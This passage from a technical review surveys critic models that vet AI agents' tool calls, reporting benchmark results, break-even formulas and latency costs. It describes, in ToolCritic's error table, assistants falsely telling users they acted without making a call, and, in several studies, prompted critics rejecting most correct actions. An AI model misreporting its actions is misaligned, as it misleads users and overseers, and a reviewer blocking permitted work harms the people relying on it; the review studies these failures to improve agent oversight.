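| Revision loop | GPT-4o, handwritten criteria | 84.6% | 91.5% |
| Selector | GPT-4o, handwritten criteria | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| Grader | GPT-4o, handwritten criteria | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| Revision loop | GPT-5 mini, handwritten criteria | 87.6% | 91.0% |
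| Revision loop | GPT-5 mini, automatically optimized | 90.4% | 92.5% |

The best version raised accuracy by 5.5 points when no tool fitted and by 1.6 points on the tool-use suite. The simplest reviewer, which scored 89.6%, already achieved most of the larger gain. Any reviewer that discourages calls has an advantage on these cases, because making no call is always right. GPT-4o's advantage on the no-tool cases disappeared with the handwritten criteria, which required the reviewer to interpret the response charitably, accept sensible defaults and not be pedantic.

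These differences may also be less stable than they appear in the table. In a separate experiment, Ta and colleagues report 90.4% on the no-tool cases for a GPT-4o reviewer with handwritten criteria, compared with 84.6% in their complete results. They don't explain the discrepancy, which is larger than the best gain in the table.

### Correcting an over-sceptical reviewer

The minimal prompt covered only whether the response was correct in the context of the conversation, so the reviewer could require an answer before the call had run. The instruction to treat a tool call as a complete step removed most of the needless rounds this caused, but review still didn't help in every case. With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer and no other criteria, the score on the tool-use suite was 90.5%, slightly below that of the actor alone.

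Ta and colleagues then improved the reviewer's prompt with GEPA, an automatic method that repeatedly collects cases the reviewer judged wrongly and has a language model diagnose the errors and propose a better prompt. Only the reviewer's prompt changes. The prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599, and accuracy rose over the handwritten version by 2.8 points on the no-tool cases and 1.5 on the tool-use suite.

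Some of the new rules in the prompt would be useful almost anywhere, such as approving a call only if the tool can produce what the user asked for. Others look more like conventions of the benchmark. For example, unless the tool's documentation specifies otherwise, the reviewer should prefer 0.03 to 3 for a rate of 3% and treat thresholds as inclusive. A deployed tool with vague documentation might follow the opposite convention.

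The paper doesn't describe a held-out set for the optimization, so BFCL's other single-turn collection, which its community contributed, is a useful check on whether the gains carry over. On that collection, the optimized reviewer raised accuracy on the no-tool cases from 77.6% to 83.6% but lowered the tool-use score from 79.2% to 78.5%. Within the tool-use score, accuracy rose by 3.3 points when the actor had one function to choose from and fell by 1.5 points when it had several. The reviewer's gains in recognizing that no tool fits therefore seem to carry over better than its gains in making correct calls.

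### Where the τ²-bench gain came from

On the longer conversations of τ²-bench, the revision loop raised average success from 48.7% to 55.8%. The average weights the three domains equally, and the whole gain came from telecom. In the table, "specific" means a prompt written for τ²-bench, which emphasizes policies and preconditions.

| Method and prompt | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
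| Actor alone | 42.0% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% |
| Revision loop, minimal | 40.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Revision loop, specific | 40.7% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 52.9% |
| Selector, minimal | 42.7% | 61.1% | 38.0% | 47.3% |
| Selector, specific | 48.0% | 61.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| Grader, minimal | 47.3% | 60.5% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Grader, specific | 46.7% | 65.8% | 48.8% | 53.8% |

The dips in airline and retail are too small to count as harm, but they give no sign of a benefit either. With three attempts at each of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, they amount to about two of 150 airline attempts and one of 342 retail attempts. On those two domains, the grader with the specific prompt averaged 56%, while the actor alone and the best revision loop each averaged about 52%. A developer who chose the revision loop for its overall average would be relying on a result from one domain.

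Ta and colleagues don't explain why telecom benefited so much. A telecom agent has to guide the customer through changes to a phone it can't inspect directly, so a comment about a missed step may help more than choosing among five similar next steps.

The paper also classifies the failures with and without the reviewer. Its percentages are shares of the failures, so one type of error can take up a larger share because others became rarer. Multiplying each share by the failure rate (51.3% for the actor alone and 44.2% with review) gives the share of all tasks that failed for each reason. This assumes the classification covers the same runs as the averages, which the paper doesn't specify.

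| Type of failure | Actor alone, share of all tasks | With review, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Violated a policy | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Missed something in the context | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Gave a wrong argument | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Added too much text | 5.1% | 11.9% |

On this estimate, review made almost no difference to wrong-tool errors and argument mismatches. The gain came from fewer policy and context errors, and an increase in excessive text cancelled about half of it. Ta and colleagues attribute the extra text to the same over-scepticism as before: the reviewer flagged responses that contained only a tool call.

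The policy errors include skipped preconditions. In one example, an agent tries to book a flight without checking that a seat is available, and the reviewer points out the missing check. The reviewer needs only the written policy and the transcript to notice this. Choosing the right tool and values may require the same judgement the actor already got wrong, though the failure counts alone can't establish that this is the cause.

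### When review does more good than harm

Zhang's formula for self-correction also gives a break-even point for review. If the actor alone fails on a share *e* of tasks, and review repairs a share *h* of those failures and spoils a share *r* of the successes, then

net change = *e* · *h* − (1 − *e*) · *r*,

which is positive only if

*e* > *r* / (*h* + *r*).

If the actor fails less often than that, review lowers the success rate.

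Ta and colleagues report that their reviewer based on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, corrected 36.8% of the actor's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses, which they describe as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1. The two percentages have different denominators, so the reviewer does not necessarily make three corrections for every response it spoils. If the actor is right 90% of the time, the reviewer sees nine times as many correct responses it could spoil as errors it could correct. At the reported rates, corrections and spoiled responses are equal in number when the actor's error rate is 0.117 / (0.368 + 0.117), or 24%. With GPT-4o's rates, measured with the same type of handwritten prompt, this break-even error rate is 27%.

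However, these rates don't fit the accuracy that Ta and colleagues report. GPT-4o alone is wrong on 9.1% of the tool-use suite and 15.1% of the no-tool cases, both well below 24%, so review should have reduced accuracy to about 83.6% and 80.5%, respectively. They instead report 91.8% and 91.0% with this reviewer.

The paper also defines the rates as shares of all test cases. That can't be right either, because the reviewer would then have corrected errors in 36.8% of cases, although the actor was wrong in at most 15.1%. The rates could instead be shares of the cases in which the reviewer intervened. The reported gains would then require it to intervene in about 4% of the tool-use cases and 24% of the no-tool cases, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't define the rates that way. The 24% threshold therefore only illustrates the rule and isn't a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy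 a reviewer.

A stricter standard for rejecting calls can lower the break-even point considerably. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) describes a critic that looks for argument values the user never supplied. When it finds one, it blocks the call and names the argument in a message such as "ungrounded: date". With the threshold set to flag 1% of other calls by mistake, it caught 38.7% of one small model's calls with invented values. If every caught call led to a repair and every false alarm spoiled a correct call, the break-even point would be 2.5%. If the actor repaired only half of the caught calls, it would be about 5%. The critic could therefore help even a fairly reliable actor, although it misses most invented values.

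### How actors respond to correction

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) presents the same break-even rule and tests it. Its critic, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted whether a run would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted risk was above a threshold, the program either undid the last action and had the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The critic judged the run as a whole rather than checking a call against the user's request, and the standard warning didn't identify a specific mistake.

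The same critic had very different effects on different agents. On HotpotQA's factual questions, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the version, while GLM-4.7 started at 70.3% and lost at most 3.6 points. In a 50-task pilot on a household-task simulator, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with a repair rate of about 12% and a spoil rate of about 56%. Those rates put the break-even failure rate at 82%, below the agent's 89%, so the rule predicted a small gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

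More detailed criticism did not reliably help. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. On HotpotQA, this raised Qwen-3-8B's success from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without intervention. MiniMax-M2.1's success fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and the warning made it abandon it. Ray and Goyal's text-game agents benefited from detailed feedback, but that feedback listed the acceptable options and followed an actual error.

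Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the largest gain any critic could achieve by undoing actions. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success on HotpotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would raise it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. They therefore recommend selection when a critic's interventions cause more failures than they prevent. An agent that moves money can't complete a task twice and keep the better outcome. It can still choose among several proposed calls before running any, but this helps only if at least one of them is right.

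Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the harm more directly. They took 1,864 recorded runs and tried four kinds of correction at every step except the last, producing about 82,000 alternative continuations. The agent received a prompt to reflect, a critic's comments with a corrected next action, advice based on past failures, or an action written by a stronger model, which it executed as given. On tasks that involve writing code to control simulated apps, they examined runs that had originally succeeded. A correction at a random step lowered the average score of these runs, whichever kind it was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest average loss was 0.14 for an agent based on Gemma and 0.32 for one based on Qwen. (Some of this could be chance, since an agent that resumes halfway through a successful run may fail without any correction.)

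The best step at which to intervene also depended on the kind of correction. The four kinds were moderately consistent in which runs they could save, but their rankings of the steps within a run were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.19. A critic trained to decide when to send comments may therefore be poor at deciding when to replace an action.

Li and colleagues built a trigger that limits the share of successful runs it may disturb and uses past outcomes to estimate where a correction would help. It improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing that they tested, by an average of 7.8 points. Tightly limiting the disturbance of successful runs worked better than correcting more runs, which is consistent with the break-even rule for agents that usually succeed.

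### SPARC: feedback with evidence and a suggested correction

Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe an open-source IBM library that developers can add to existing agents. Its component for reviewing calls before they run is called SPARC, and it has three kinds of checks:

- Ordinary code runs a schema check.
- One or more language models judge whether the tool is appropriate, whether the conversation supports the values, and whether earlier steps have met the call's prerequisites.
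- A transformation check finds values in the wrong unit or format, such as a date or currency, and converts them to what the tool requires.

In an example from Agent Toolkit's *SPARC* documentation, a user wants to email team@company.com, but the call contains teams@company.com. The wrong address is a valid string, so it passes the schema check, and a language model has to detect the extra letter. If SPARC rejects a call, it can return the type of problem, the evidence for it and a suggested correction. The actor then revises the call.

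In tests on τ-bench's airline tasks, SPARC used the schema checks and two language-model checks, one for invented values and one for violated constraints. The table shows the average success rate and the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed (pass^4).

| Actor | Average success, alone | Average success, with SPARC | pass^4, alone | pass^4, with SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 48.5% | 26% | 30% |
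| GPT-4o mini, reviewed by GPT-4o | 17.5% | 18.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Mistral Large, up to 60 steps | 12.0% | 13.0% | 0% | 4% |

Agent Toolkit describes GPT-4o mini's pass^4 result as a 300% improvement. The figures are consistent with four attempts at each of the 50 airline tasks, which would make this an improvement from one task to four. For GPT-4o, the improvement would be from 13 tasks to 15, with three more successes in 200 attempts overall. Wright and colleagues suggest that SPARC is most useful when the actor's first proposal is nearly right, but these tests are too small to show whether that is true. The tests show little sign of the large losses that Vasudev and colleagues found, perhaps because these actors fail so often that there are few successful runs for the critic to disrupt.

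SPARC correctly judged 88.1% of a set of correct and incorrect single-turn calls derived from BFCL. For multi-turn calls, Agent Toolkit reports an accuracy of 86.6%, a precision of 94.4% and a recall of 90.5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of that class that the detector flags. These three figures are consistent only if about 90% of the multi-turn examples belonged to one class. Always giving that class's verdict would therefore have been right about 90% of the time, more often than SPARC was, and SPARC misjudged roughly half of the examples in the smaller class.

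### Replacing the call or asking the user

If the critic proposes a replacement call, the program can run it directly. The actor then can't misinterpret the critic's feedback, but if the replacement is wrong, the program runs the wrong call. TwinCheck limits this risk by requiring the critic to pick the replacement over the original call both when it is shown first and when it is shown second. Other designs rely on a critic that is much stronger than the actor.

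*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic of the second kind on τ-bench's retail tasks. The actors were GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the critic was GPT-6 Luna with a high level of reasoning. The critic could approve a proposal, replace it with a single call or suggest one question for the customer. It could read the store's policy and the conversation but not the database, so when it lacked a fact, it had to replace the proposal with a lookup or suggest a question.

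For each proposed call, the program chose at random, with equal probability, whether to use the critic or run the call directly. This let Sawarni and colleagues estimate how reviewing a particular type of call affected the success of the whole task. They did not need to replay each run with and without review, which was the method Dai and Huang used for TwinCheck.

For GPT-5 nano, review had a positive estimated effect on both calls that read data and calls that changed it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the effect on calls that read data was close to zero overall, although reviewing lookups of account details helped. Nine policies that each reviewed only one type of call all raised GPT-5 nano's estimated success rate over no review, and separate runs of the policies also showed gains.

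Some of the benefit probably comes from giving difficult decisions to a better model. When GPT-6 Luna replaces a call from GPT-5 nano, it does part of the actor's job, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of that substitution from the benefit of detecting the error. It also measures only the combined effect of approval, replacement and questions. To find out which response works best, researchers could randomize what happens after a rejection, sending some rejected calls back with criticism, replacing others and referring the rest to the user.

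## Critics trained for the task

Most of the critics described so far were prompted general-purpose models. A developer can instead train a small model only to judge tool calls. This training needs many labeled examples of wrong calls, but ordinary tool-use datasets contain mostly correct ones. Researchers therefore either use a model to generate mistakes or collect the mistakes that models make on tasks with known answers.

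### ToolCritic's eight errors

*ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used invented mistakes. It started with correct conversations from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, in which an assistant helps with tasks such as booking a bus, and defined eight kinds of mistake the assistant could make.

| Error | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Calls a tool that doesn't suit the task |
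| Premature call | Calls a tool before the user has given all the required information |
| Required argument | Gets a required value wrong |
| Optional argument | Omits an optional value, adds a needless one or gets one wrong |
| False confirmation | Tells the user it has acted when it made no call |
| Hesitation | Has everything it needs but delays the call |
| Invented information | Makes up a fact that it should have looked up |
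| Misread result | Makes a correct call and then contradicts the result |

For example, an assistant makes a premature call when it searches for buses from Vancouver to Seattle on 15 March before the user has named a day. The last four errors in the table involve no call or appear only after the call has run, so ToolCritic reviews every response. In the published examples, a faulty turn often contains the call, its result and the reply together. To stop a call before it runs, a developer would have to show the critic the call without the result or reply.

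Hamad and colleagues made the training data by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a correct conversation and five to seven handwritten examples of one type of error. The model rewrote one turn to contain that error and added a label and an explanation. This produced 300 conversations for each of eight error types, or 2,400 in all, and the researchers added 2,400 correct ones. They checked ten conversations per error type by hand and regenerated the set if more than one didn't fit the definition.

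A Llama 3.1 8B model trained as a critic outputs either "no error" or the type of error with an explanation. When the critic reports an error, the assistant uses the explanation to revise its response once. The revision goes to the user without a second review, which limits the delay but leaves a bad correction unchecked.

On invented errors held back from training, the critic had a recall of about 90% and a precision of about 80%. Hamad and colleagues then tested it on the real mistakes of three assistants. At each turn, the assistant received the correct conversation so far, so an early mistake couldn't affect later turns. A conversation counted as a success if the assistant made all the necessary calls and no unnecessary calls that changed state.

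| Assistant | Alone | Self-correction | Critic names the error | Critic also explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.2% |

More than half of Claude's gain came from the explanation, probably because "wrong argument" doesn't tell an assistant which argument to change. Llama's figures are weak evidence because each is an average of two runs with a standard deviation as large as the average, which means that one of the two runs had no successes. Even Claude failed on 72% of the conversations, although the critic had caught nine in ten invented errors. The success rates don't separate conversations where the critic missed the mistake from those where the assistant failed to repair it.

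### IBM's ToolRM: a score for each call

A reward model scores an output, and a developer can use the score to choose among candidates or to train the actor. Two unrelated works call their reward model ToolRM. IBM's ToolRM (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) takes the tool descriptions, the conversation and a proposed call as input and returns a single score.

To collect real mistakes for training, the researchers had eleven open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters attempt tasks with known answers, and kept the calls that differed from those answers. They also replaced the names of tools and arguments with random strings, in case the models had memorized the original tasks. This gave 180,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong response, including 10,000 for requests where the right response was to make no call.

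If *x* is the request with its context, *y*⁺ the correct call, *y*⁻ the wrong one and *r* the score, the model treats the probability that *y*⁺ is better as

*P*(*y*⁺ is better) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training raises the probability that the critic prefers the better call in each pair, and a small penalty keeps the scores centred on zero. The probability depends only on the difference between the two calls' scores, so the scores are suited to ranking candidates. A score isn't the probability that a call is correct, so a developer who wants to block single calls still has to find a threshold.

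Agarwal and colleagues also built FC-RewardBench, from which Ma and colleagues took the single requests they used to measure how often critics reject correct defaults. It pairs 1,500 correct calls from BFCL's single-turn tasks with wrong calls from 25 models of up to 685 billion parameters. The error is a wrong argument value in 650 pairs, a wrong function name in 403 and the wrong number of calls in 245. Only 124 pairs have an error that a schema check would be sure to catch, such as a missing required argument. On the benchmark, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of ToolRM beat every other model tested, including six prompted models of 70 billion parameters or more that each scored above 80%.

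Agarwal and colleagues tested ToolRM by having each actor write 32 responses and using ToolRM to pick one. The average score of the smallest actor, Qwen3-0.6B, across five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B achieved with a single response. Better actors gained much less. On BFCL, the largest ToolRM added 5.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.4 for Qwen3-32B and 0.2 for xLAM-2-32b, a model tuned for tool calls. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, it lowered the accuracy of all four xLAM models tested, by up to 5.4 points.

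Selecting training data by ToolRM's score can also improve the actor. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61.0% after training on 16,000 examples of tool use, 62.5% after training on the half that ToolRM scored highest, and 58.4% after training on a random half.

### Alibaba's ToolRM: a critique and a choice

*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents the other ToolRM, from the University of Macau and Alibaba's Qwen team. Given two candidate responses, this model analyzes the faults of each and selects the better one.

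Five models generated the candidate responses, and a program scored each one against the known answer. A response scores 0 if it has the wrong number of calls or repeats one. Otherwise, the program matches each correct call with the most similar proposed call to the same tool, calculates the share of arguments that are identical, and averages these shares. In the $30 case, `money_request` with an amount of 300 scores 0.5 because one of its two arguments is right, while `money_transfer` scores 0. These two could form a training pair that teaches the model to prefer the request for $300. The model therefore learns to rank wrong calls by how many details they get wrong, which doesn't always match how much harm they would do.

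Li, Tu and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the score of a single response, but it learned to imitate the distribution of scores instead of analysing the calls. They switched to 30,000 pairs, chosen to favour complex tasks and to balance the data sources and the gaps in score. For each pair, the model writes several critiques, each ending in a choice. A right choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training reinforces a critique according to its advantage:

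advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

This training doesn't require anyone to write example critiques. But the reward depends only on the choice, so nothing directly ensures that the critic's reasons are sound.

ToolRM's critiques helped an actor model correct itself, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the benchmark ACEBench by 11.4 points compared with using no critic. Critiques from a reasoning model of the same size without critic training raised it by 9.4 points. Training added the other 2.0 points and shortened the average critique from 3,211 tokens to 1,111, so for this use it reduced token use more than it improved accuracy.

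### ToolPRM: scoring the parts of a call

A reward model can also intervene while the actor is still writing the call. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ToolPRM*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 5.1 million labelled steps. The labels cover the function name, each argument, the arguments together, the whole call and the whole response. After each step, the model predicts a plus or a minus sign. If *z*₊ and *z*₋ are its raw outputs for the two signs, the score is

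*s* = e^*z*₊ / (e^*z*₊ + e^*z*₋).

The program keeps *N* partial calls, has the actor extend each in *M* ways, and retains the *N* extensions with the highest scores. In the $30 case, it could discard `money_transfer` before the actor filled in an amount. Increasing *M* helped more than increasing *N*, which Lin and colleagues attribute to later arguments being unable to repair a wrong function name. The method requires control over how the actor generates text, so it suits open models better than those available only as a service.

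ToolPRM raised the BFCL average from 82.8% to 85.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter actor, from 86.9% to 88.9% for a 3-billion one and from 88.7% to 89.5% for a 7-billion one. For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained a model on the same data to score only complete responses. It classified 98.4% of the held-out responses correctly, against 99.4% for ToolPRM. But when it was used to choose among complete responses, the 3-billion and 7-billion actors scored 86.0% and 87.4%, lower than with no critic. Part of the loss may come from random sampling, which gives the critic worse candidates than the actor's single most likely answer. Still, near-perfect accuracy on mistakes like those in the training data did not guarantee better results on BFCL, a different benchmark.

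### CAST: using critiques to train the actor

Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, train a critic and then use its critiques to train an actor:

1. Qwen3-32B attempts each of τ-bench's 500 retail training tasks five times.
2. A team of language-model agents labels every action as valid or invalid and writes the reason. It looks for invented facts, broken rules and wrong tools, and it may consult information that a critic would not have in use, such as the correct sequence of actions.
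3. A model of 4 or 8 billion parameters learns to produce these verdicts and reasons from only what was known at each step.
4. Qwen3-32B repeats the tasks with the new critic reviewing its actions.
5. Another small model learns to act from the successful runs, which include the critiques.

The extra information makes the labels more reliable, but Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge that the context available at a step is often not enough to determine its label. For example, if a parcel has not been delivered and the actor never looked up its status, the critic can only learn to object to the missing check.

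The 4-billion-parameter actor solved 16.5% of retail tasks on all four attempts, compared with 12.2% for the same model trained on successful runs without critiques. Its average success was slightly lower, at 26.1% against 27.6%. Results in domains outside the training data were mixed. In airline tasks, average success fell from 32.5% before training to 19.0% after. In telecom, the 8-billion-parameter actor with its critic improved from 5.6% to 27.8% on four-attempt success, but there were only 18 tasks, so this is a change from one task to five. Having the critic review the smaller actor during use lowered its four-attempt success in retail from 16.5% to 9.6%.

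### Noticing, naming and correcting an error

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which part of the work a critic does badly. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests the parts separately. It places an error in a sequence of tool calls and checks whether a model notices the error, names its type and corrects it. The model has already seen the tool's response, unlike a critic that reviews calls before execution. The table gives the scores of five of the 14 models.

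| Model | Notices | Names | Corrects the tool | Corrects the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 69.7 | 86.1 | 80.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.6 | 55.7 | 84.9 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1 | 52.8 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 29.2 | 73.8 | 65.2 |
| ToolACE-8B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 14.2 | 13.2 |

The general-purpose models were much better at correcting a call than at naming what was wrong with it, so a critic that can't classify a fault may still propose a good repair. ToolACE-8B, which was trained specifically to make tool calls, could hardly judge them. Huang, Fang and colleagues attribute this to training on narrow data, which damaged its ability to follow other instructions. The hardest errors to notice were calls to the wrong tool with valid arguments, like the $30 transfer, because the environment returns no error. Weaker models also treated correct steps as errors.

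Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProcessBench* that models judging an actor's steps generally tend to approve them. Their benchmark contains 1,000 runs by five actors, in which humans labelled 8,509 steps as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral) or −1 (harmful). The best closed model and the best open one both gave +1 too often, especially to neutral steps. Going by the published shares, a judge that gave every step +1 would be right about 63% of the time. At least eight of the 11 open models tested scored lower than that.

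The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or recognized that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. This gap matters for review before execution because the critic has to stop the first wrong call. Later steps are easier to label because the benchmark also counts steps that depend on an earlier error as wrong. The judges also saw what happened after each step, which a critic can't see before execution.

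Reinforcement learning on the labels for 800 of the runs also raised a model's accuracy on the other 200, from 55.3% to 74.6%. But the 1,000 runs cover only 200 tasks, so if runs of the same task were in both sets, some of the gain could come from familiarity with the tasks.

### A small trained critic against a large prompted one

CAST provides the most direct comparison of critics in actual use. Saeidi and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the actor and changed only the critic. The averages below cover retail, the domain used to train the small critics, and three domains not used in their training.

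| Critic | Average success | All four attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| CAST critic, 4 billion parameters | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| CAST critic, 8 billion parameters | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The trained critics made the actor more consistent but did not increase how often it succeeded. Its successes were concentrated in fewer tasks, which it completed every time. The large prompted models did harm because they rejected too many actions. According to the published counts, GPT-4.1 flagged about 66% of correct actions, compared with 18% for the 4-billion-parameter critic and 15% for the 8-billion-parameter critic.

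This seems to contradict the leniency Fan and colleagues found, but the models and prompts differ. Saeidi and colleagues' critics also had to judge an action without seeing its result, and this led to more false rejections in Xia and colleagues' test too. A prompted judge therefore has to be tested in the setting where it will be used to see whether it is too strict or too lenient. The small critics also had a considerable advantage because they had trained on the same actor's mistakes.

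In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) test whether a judge picks the correct action over a wrong one at 984 points in tasks from four benchmarks. Because the judge only compares two actions, the test can't show whether it approves too many actions. They trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on part of the BFCL and ToolSandbox data and kept GTA and ToolTalk out of training to test the models on unfamiliar data.

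| Critic | BFCL | ToolSandbox | GTA | ToolTalk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 30.1% | 37.8% | 63.5% | 66.2% | 49.4% |
| Trained to copy verdicts | 47.7% | 77.7% | 38.1% | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| Trained to copy reasoning and verdicts | 57.7% | 83.0% | 55.1% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 86.4% | 70.0% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 44.1% | 83.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% | 74.4% |
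| Claude 4.5 Haiku, prompted | 45.9% | 70.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% | 75.1% |

The small critic has the best average, but its whole lead comes from BFCL. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks it averages 79.0%, behind GPT-5 at 84.9% and Claude 4.5 Haiku at 92.3%. The large models' BFCL scores are also odd. GPT-5 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it preferred the call labelled wrong more often than the one labelled correct. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were also two of the three models that vetted the pairs. The small critic may partly have learned BFCL's conventions, which in the brake-pedal example differed from what a user would want.

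The training method strongly affected transfer. On GTA and ToolTalk together, the untrained model was 64.9% accurate. Training it to copy verdicts lowered accuracy to 51.6%, and training it to copy a larger model's reasoning lowered it to 56.0%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 79.0%. ToolCritic, which was trained to copy labelled explanations, was meant only for the 40 tools in its data. Hamad and colleagues give a few examples with other tools but do not claim that it generalizes.

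On the benchmark of Li, Tu and colleagues, which excludes BFCL from training, the best 4-billion-parameter ToolRM was right on 71.9% of pairs, compared with 64.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best prompted model. However, InternLM2-7B-Reward, a general reward model with no special training on tool calls, reached 71.2%. The scoring rules favour it somewhat. A judge that compares two responses must choose correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. InternLM2 scores each response separately, so order doesn't affect it and guessing would score 50%.

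Li, Yao and colleagues estimated that the commercial models cost significantly more per judgement than their small trained critics. But the developer must first pay for training labels, and may have to pay again when the tools or the policy change. A trained critic is therefore most attractive for a fixed set of tools that is heavily used. If the tools change often, the results on unfamiliar benchmarks favour a strong prompted model, provided that someone has measured how often it wrongly rejects calls.

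### Invented errors and real ones

Invented errors are easy to produce in any quantity, but their frequencies are artificial. ToolCritic's training set has the same number of each type of error, and half of its conversations contain one. When the critic reviewed Claude 3 Sonnet's real conversations, it found no error in 77% of turns, and premature calls were the most common error it reported. Real errors also occur together. An assistant that calls a tool too early will often have to guess an argument as well, whereas a training conversation with an invented error contains only one deliberate error, in its last turn.

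Many invented errors are also bad examples. Huang, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate the mistakes of other models and kept only 18.6% of the generated data after checking it by hand. Li, Yao and colleagues inserted wrong actions into correct runs to create extra training data. This raised two of their critics' scores on GTA by more than 22% in relative terms, but on ToolTalk it slightly harmed one and barely helped the other.

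Collecting real mistakes avoids the problem of imitation, but it matters which models make them. Li, Tu and colleagues thought the wrong calls in FC-RewardBench were too easy for strong judges to spot, so they collected theirs from seven of the best tool-calling models. The prompted models they tested scored between 58% and 64%, though some of the difference from FC-RewardBench arises because the models had to be right in both orders. A critic trained on the obvious mistakes of small models may therefore be poorly prepared for the subtler errors of a strong actor.

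Real mistakes can be hard to label correctly. Agarwal and colleagues count any call that differs from the reference answer as wrong, and Lin and colleagues label each step by exact match with an accepted answer. If a request has several good answers and the dataset lists only one, the others are labelled as errors and the critic learns to reject them. CAST's annotators instead judge each action on its merits. Because those actions come from the actor that the critic will review, the critic may need new examples when the developer replaces that actor with a better one.

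## Which calls to review, and what review costs

A trained or prompted critic adds at least one model call to every tool call it reviews. Ta and colleagues timed their GPT-4o reviewer on single BFCL requests and whole τ²-bench conversations, allowing it to send a response back up to five times.

| | Actor alone | With reviewer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL request, mean | 1.27 s | 7.87 s | 6.2 times |
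| BFCL request, median | 0.79 s | 4.44 s | 5.6 times |
| BFCL request, 95th percentile | 3.53 s | 22.1 s | 6.3 times |
| τ²-bench conversation, mean | 158.7 s | 384.3 s | 2.4 times |
| τ²-bench conversation, median | 116.2 s | 259.0 s | 2.2 times |
| τ²-bench conversation, 95th percentile | 469.1 s | 988.0 s | 2.1 times |

On τ²-bench, a conversation has about 40 turns, so the reviewer added roughly 5.6 seconds per turn, compared with 6.6 seconds per BFCL request. The relative increase is smaller on τ²-bench mainly because a turn there already took about 4 seconds without review.

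Ta and colleagues suggest skipping the reviewer for high volumes of simple requests, or using it only on uncertain cases. They consider the added delay more acceptable in long tasks where accuracy matters, and note that review may pay for itself if it prevents needless calls to paid services.

Review can also make the task longer, because an agent whose action is blocked has to find another approach. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, in *The Verifier Tax*, tested runtime checks on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The checks intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but they lengthened conversations and used more computation without ensuring that the agent completed the task safely.

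Reviewing fewer calls would avoid much of this delay. At 5.6 seconds per review, checking one turn in six of a 40-turn conversation would add about 38 seconds, compared with 226 for checking every turn. This is worthwhile only if the skipped calls rarely contain errors that matter.

### Reviewing only state-changing calls

ProvenanceGuard exempts calls that only read data. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, give statistical evidence for this kind of rule. They compared runs by three models on τ-bench with a successful run of the same task. For each run, they counted how many state-changing calls it had above or below the number in the successful run (*d*₁), and did the same for all other calls (*d*₂). They then fitted a logistic regression of the form

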